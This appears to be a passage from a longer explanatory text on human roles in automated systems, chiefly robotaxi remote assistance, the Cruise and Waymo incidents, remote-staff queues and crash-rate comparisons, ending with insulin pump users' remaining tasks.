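A validation test with 15 people will probably miss rare errors. If one user in 20 makes a certain mistake, the test has a 54% chance of revealing it, but if only one in 1,000 makes it, the chance is 1.5%. A dose limit is therefore still useful after a successful test, because thousands of people will use the pump several times a day.

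Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them intervene, override the output or bring the system to a safe stop. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this requirement has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

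## Full automation and the people who remain

A driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to catch its mistakes or take control when it gets stuck. The people who remain work elsewhere. They answer the car's requests for help, collect it when it breaks down and talk to the police after a crash.

### What the car has to do alone

A Level 3 car can request a takeover when it can't continue. A Level 4 car has to do four jobs itself:

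- It has to detect its own limits, such as fog too thick for its sensors or a road layout that its map doesn't show.
- It has to handle faults, which takes a second way to brake, steer and power the computers, because nobody can press a pedal if the first one fails.
- It has to reach a safe stop when it can't or shouldn't go on.
- After a crash, it has to recognise that it hit something, decide whether moving would make matters worse, and alert people who can send help.

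Detecting limits is harder than handling faults because a broken part usually produces an error signal, while a car that misinterprets what is in front of it may produce none.

Engineers call the safe stop a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A car stopped on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station can still endanger people.

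The car also has to choose whether to brake in its lane, pull over to the kerb or drive on to a better place to stop. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gives the example of a lorry that pulls off the motorway when nobody answers its request for help. Braking in a straight line requires little knowledge of the surroundings, but to pull over, the vehicle needs an accurate picture of the space it is about to cross, including what is directly in front of its wheels.

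### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. The Nissan's driver fled.

Koopman reconstructed the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal on the far side of a junction, and both cars had just moved off on a green light.

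| Seconds from impact | Pedestrian | Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Steps onto the crossing | Accelerating, at 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | Leaves the Cruise car's lane | Still accelerating, at 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | Stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way | Continues |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Continues at 28 km/h |
| −0.8 | Enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | Speeds up slightly |
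| −0.25 | In front of the car | Sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The front bumper strikes her | Travelling at 30 km/h; registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | Under the car | Stops, then starts to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
| By 5 | Trapped under the car | Remote staff connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 | Still trapped | Detects wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | Still trapped | Stops for good, about 6 m further on |

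Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. A rough check supports this. At that speed, braking at 7 m/s² takes 4.8 m, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond. The car had also recorded her stopping in traffic and a vehicle on course to hit her, but its software didn't account for a possible collision between the two.

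The worse failure came after the first stop, when the system pulled over to clear the lane because it had classified the collision as a side impact. A left-side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system didn't recognise that a person was under the car. The car might have dragged her up to 30 m if the trapped front wheel hadn't spun and triggered a fault mode.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault, but the design didn't cover this situation. It would have been safer for the car to stay where it was than to complete the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November and, according to NHTSA, said the car would have stayed still with the update.

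In another article on the crash, Koopman (2024) argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by having the car wait for remote confirmation before moving. This would have caused little disruption, because crashes with pedestrians are rare and a stopped car can usually wait a few seconds.

The industry hasn't settled on this rule. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, told a senator in February 2026 that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision, with or without remote confirmation. But a Waymo car that recently hit a child in Santa Monica braked and stayed in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports. The child had minor injuries.

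What happens after a crash also depends on how people share information. Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. But the company's crisis team had to work out for itself, early the next morning, that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

According to Quinn Emanuel's report, published by Cruise (2024), before the company met with regulators, more than 100 employees knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video but didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

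Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and it left the safety of the cars to others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors. Its report is therefore better evidence about who knew what inside Cruise than about what officials saw. Cruise's chief executive later resigned, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology.

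### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person gives a vehicle information or advice from afar, and the vehicle's own system continues to do the driving. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The car encounters something ambiguous and sends a request, often with a specific question or a proposed plan. It may stop or keep driving while it waits.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who is qualified to answer it.
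3. The agent looks at the camera images and answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The car checks the answer against its current surroundings and then accepts, delays or rejects it.

Waymo says that an exchange takes seconds on average and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. The agents don't watch the cars between requests, so in Koopman's terms they are deciders rather than supervisors.

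The car's final check works best when an agent suggests a path. In an example from Waymo, an agent proposed a route around an obstacle, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Motional, another robotaxi company, says its car won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the agent suggests.

### Remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link. The link's delay makes the steering loop less stable.

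In the earlier steering example, the driver alone had a delay of 0.3 seconds and a phase margin of 38 degrees. If the same driver works remotely, and the video and steering commands each take 0.15 seconds to arrive, the total delay becomes 0.6 seconds. The phase margin falls to −13 degrees, so the car weaves more and more widely. The driver can restore the 38 degrees by responding half as strongly, but corrections then take longer, so the driver has to drive slowly.

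When an agent answers a question from a stopped car, an extra 0.3 seconds makes little difference to an exchange that takes ten, unless something changes in front of the car in the meantime.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control only when the car is nearly stationary, and the software limits them to 16 km/h. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 3 km/h with the steering at a fixed angle, but says nobody has used it outside training.

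By July 2026, Tesla had reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them:

- In July 2025, an operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 13 km/h.
- In January 2026, an operator in Austin drove into a construction barricade at 14 km/h.
- In May 2026, an operator guiding a car out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 3 km/h.

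Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that both Austin cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. Electrek emphasises that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that went well. Tesla doesn't publish how often its remote operators drive, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. The cases do show that a low speed limit reduces the damage without preventing the mistake.

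### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The table combines the companies' letters with figures from his office's later report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
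| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 16 km/h | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the unused creeping tool | 150 in the US, 250 in the Philippines |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |

All seven refused to give the rate at which their vehicles request help. Waymo called the raw number "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, because the car resolves most requests itself. It also said requests per mile had fallen over time. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. These figures are shares of the total, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

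It's hard to judge how much a service depends on its remote staff without knowing how often its cars request help. A car that requests help once a month and one that requests it every few minutes could have the same crash record, but the second would be much more vulnerable to an overloaded call centre or a failed phone network.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Agents there need a local driving licence but not an American one. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions and other complex events.

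Markey objects to the overseas staff partly because of the delay. Research cited in his report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but he acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines is short compared with the time an agent takes to read and answer a question. Knowledge of local road rules is a more serious concern, because an agent may have to interpret signs and signals. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents on those rules.

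Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Neither company published evidence on how shift length affects how accurately its specialists answer.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

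The account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), whose findings are preliminary. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 cars to deal with similar incidents.

The agent who gave the wrong answer was not overseas, so an overseas location can't explain the error. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent made it. The images may have been unclear, or the agent may have answered too quickly.

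The case also reveals a gap in the final check. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has less basis for rejecting an agent's answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself. It could treat the bus as active whenever its own estimate and the agent's answer disagree, but it would then sometimes stay stopped behind a parked bus until someone provided stronger evidence that it could move.

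### Who is responsible for a remote answer

The companies say that remote assistants don't drive. An industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, wrote in its 2023 guidance that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the driving task. Aurora, which led that guidance, says its driving system alone determines how to carry out a remote assistant's suggestion safely. Waymo says that in 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found its practices consistent with the guidance.

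Koopman replies that identifying an object or reading a traffic light is part of driving, even when someone does it for only a few seconds. After a crash, an agent may also have to work out whether a person is under the car, which is clearly a matter of safety even though it isn't steering. He objects to making the computer "responsible" because a computer is not a legal person and owes no duty of care to other road users.

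Koopman doesn't want to put all the blame on the agent, because poor procedures or an unreasonable workload can make mistakes inevitable. He thinks the companies should divide liability among themselves, so that an injured person doesn't first have to prove whether the agent or the software was at fault. He also wants states and cities to be able to regulate remote staff. Missy Cummings of George Mason University also called for regulating how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

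The Austin incident supports Koopman on the central point. The car was stopped and complying with the law until a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo also treats such answers as important, since it suspends an agent's certification after a mistake and tests applicants for colour blindness.

### A queue with 3,000 cars

Remote assistance is cheap because one person can serve many cars, provided the cars don't all need help at once. The average number of people busy helping cars is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average hours per request.

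Suppose 3,000 cars are on the road and each request takes a person one minute to handle. If each car makes one request an hour, the requests create 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 50 people on average. If each car makes six requests an hour, they occupy 300 people.

A staff of 70 could easily handle the first case. If requests arrive at random, fewer than one in 100 would have to wait for a free agent. The same staff could just about keep up with 1.4 requests per car per hour, but a backlog would grow at any higher rate.

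At six requests an hour, more than 2,200 of the 3,000 cars would be standing in the street waiting for an agent at any moment. This assumes that each car drives for ten minutes before it needs help, then stands still until an agent answers. The 70 agents answer 70 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 43 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving, one with an agent and about 32 waiting.

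The example uses Waymo's approximate fleet and staff, but the request rates are invented. Waymo says its cars drive more than four million miles a week. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, each agent covers about 340 miles of driving per hour. If every request took one minute, the agents could answer at most one every 5.7 miles, and if every request took ten seconds, about one every mile. The real rate could be far below either limit, because agents also need spare time.

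### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. During a one-day power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but the outage also caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog and delayed the answers. Waymo then paused the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

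This fits the queue example, but the total number of junctions doesn't explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed one minute of help each, the work would have taken 117 hours. That would have occupied 12 people if spread over ten hours, but 58 if packed into two. Added to the example's normal load of 50 people, this would have brought the total to 108, far more than a staff of 70 could handle.

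Other things could have made the queue worse. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble contacting anybody. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents handle each car separately, they may tell one to proceed while the car in front is still waiting. The figure of 7,000 includes only successful crossings, and Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, the staff on duty or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

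Stopping may have been safe for the cars and any passengers, but it put other people at risk. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Waymo's hotline for emergency crews was slow to answer for the same reason that the cars were waiting.

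Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems right about staffing and planning, although the confirmation rule was part of the design. Waymo had introduced the rule as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and said the rule had worked during smaller power cuts.

Waymo responded with software that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests but also removes some human checks. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service or call in more people before a queue builds up.

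### Robotaxi crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. To show whether robotaxis are safer than people, researchers also need a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads, with crashes counted in a similar way.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers. It covers driving with no one behind the wheel through January 2025. They matched the benchmark to the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service.

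Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions:

| Junction crashes with another vehicle | Reduction against the human benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

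The first interval means Waymo's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13% of the human rate. Even 13% would be a large improvement. None of the study's 11 crash types was significantly more frequent with Waymo's cars.

This comparison has several limitations. Waymo employs the researchers and supplied the mileage, although the crash reports come from a federal database. Police records miss some human crashes, while robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones, which could make robotaxis look worse. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in older cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, careful driver in a new car. The results apply only to the roads and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate.

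The study is also too small to compare deaths. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so average human drivers would probably have caused no more than one or two deaths over this distance.

In its letter to Markey, Waymo later claimed 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over a longer distance, 127 million miles. This is the company's own figure, and the letter gives no confidence interval.

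The evidence on Tesla's robotaxis is much thinner. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from about one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000 miles. The comparison with human drivers also depends on the benchmark. Tesla's figure for the average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate look four times as high. Against another estimate of one every 500,000 miles or so, it looks almost nine times as high.

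These benchmarks don't count crashes the same way as robotaxi reports, which include cases where another driver backs into a stationary car. Some of Tesla's cars also had a safety monitor on board, so the figure isn't a crash rate for driverless cars. The numbers are reason for concern and for collecting better data, but they don't support a precise ranking.

### Why driver assistance needs a separate comparison

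A crash rate for supervised driver assistance measures the system and the driver together, and a robotaxi's crash rate measures the automatic system together with its remote staff and maintenance crews.

Suppose a driver assistance system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and the driver catches 99% of them. The car then crashes once every million miles. A robotaxi has no driver to catch its errors, so if it makes one every 500,000 miles, it crashes twice as often, even though its automation is 50 times more reliable. Someone who compared only the crash rates would conclude that the driver assistance system had the better automation.

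People use driver assistance mainly on motorways, which are safer, while robotaxis have done much of their driving in cities. When conditions become difficult, an assisted driver can switch the system off and drive by hand, whereas a robotaxi has to keep driving itself, request help or stop.

Crashes are also harder to count with driver assistance than with robotaxis. A robotaxi company knows when one of its cars has crashed and how far its fleet has driven. A carmaker may not learn about a minor crash in a customer's car, or may not publish how far customers drove with the system on. Drivers may also switch the system off shortly before impact, as happened in many of the Tesla override crashes, and a count limited to crashes with the system on at the moment of impact would leave those crashes out.

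A fair comparison would have to use the same roads, the same definition of a crash and every mile of a trip, including those where the assisted driver took over.

### What a pump user still has to do

An insulin user who no longer has to announce meals still has work to do. Lal and colleagues stress that these systems depend entirely on continuous, accurate glucose readings, a stable connection to the pump and insulin that reaches the body. With the open-source systems they describe, the user also has to stay within Bluetooth range of the phone or other device that runs the algorithm.

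A gap in sensor readings can do more harm when the patient doesn't announce meals. Suppose the example patient's sensor expires at the start of a 60 g meal, and the replacement takes two hours to start working. If the patient announces the meal, the pump can deliver the 6 units immediately, without a reading. Otherwise, the controller cannot detect the food and delivers only the preset basal rate. If the food raises glucose by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, as assumed earlier, the patient's glucose then rises from 110 to 290 mg/dL before the new sensor gives its first reading.

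The patient can prevent this by estimating the carbohydrate and ordering a bolus by hand. But someone who hasn't counted carbohydrates for a year may be out of practice, like Bainbridge's control-room operators. Replacing the sensor well before a meal would also avoid the problem, but someone has to plan the replacement.

The controller can't fix a loose pump or a failed infusion set. A robotaxi company can send a crew to collect a broken car, but a pump user normally has to find the fault, replace the set and, if necessary, inject insulin with a pen, within hours and sometimes in the middle of the night.
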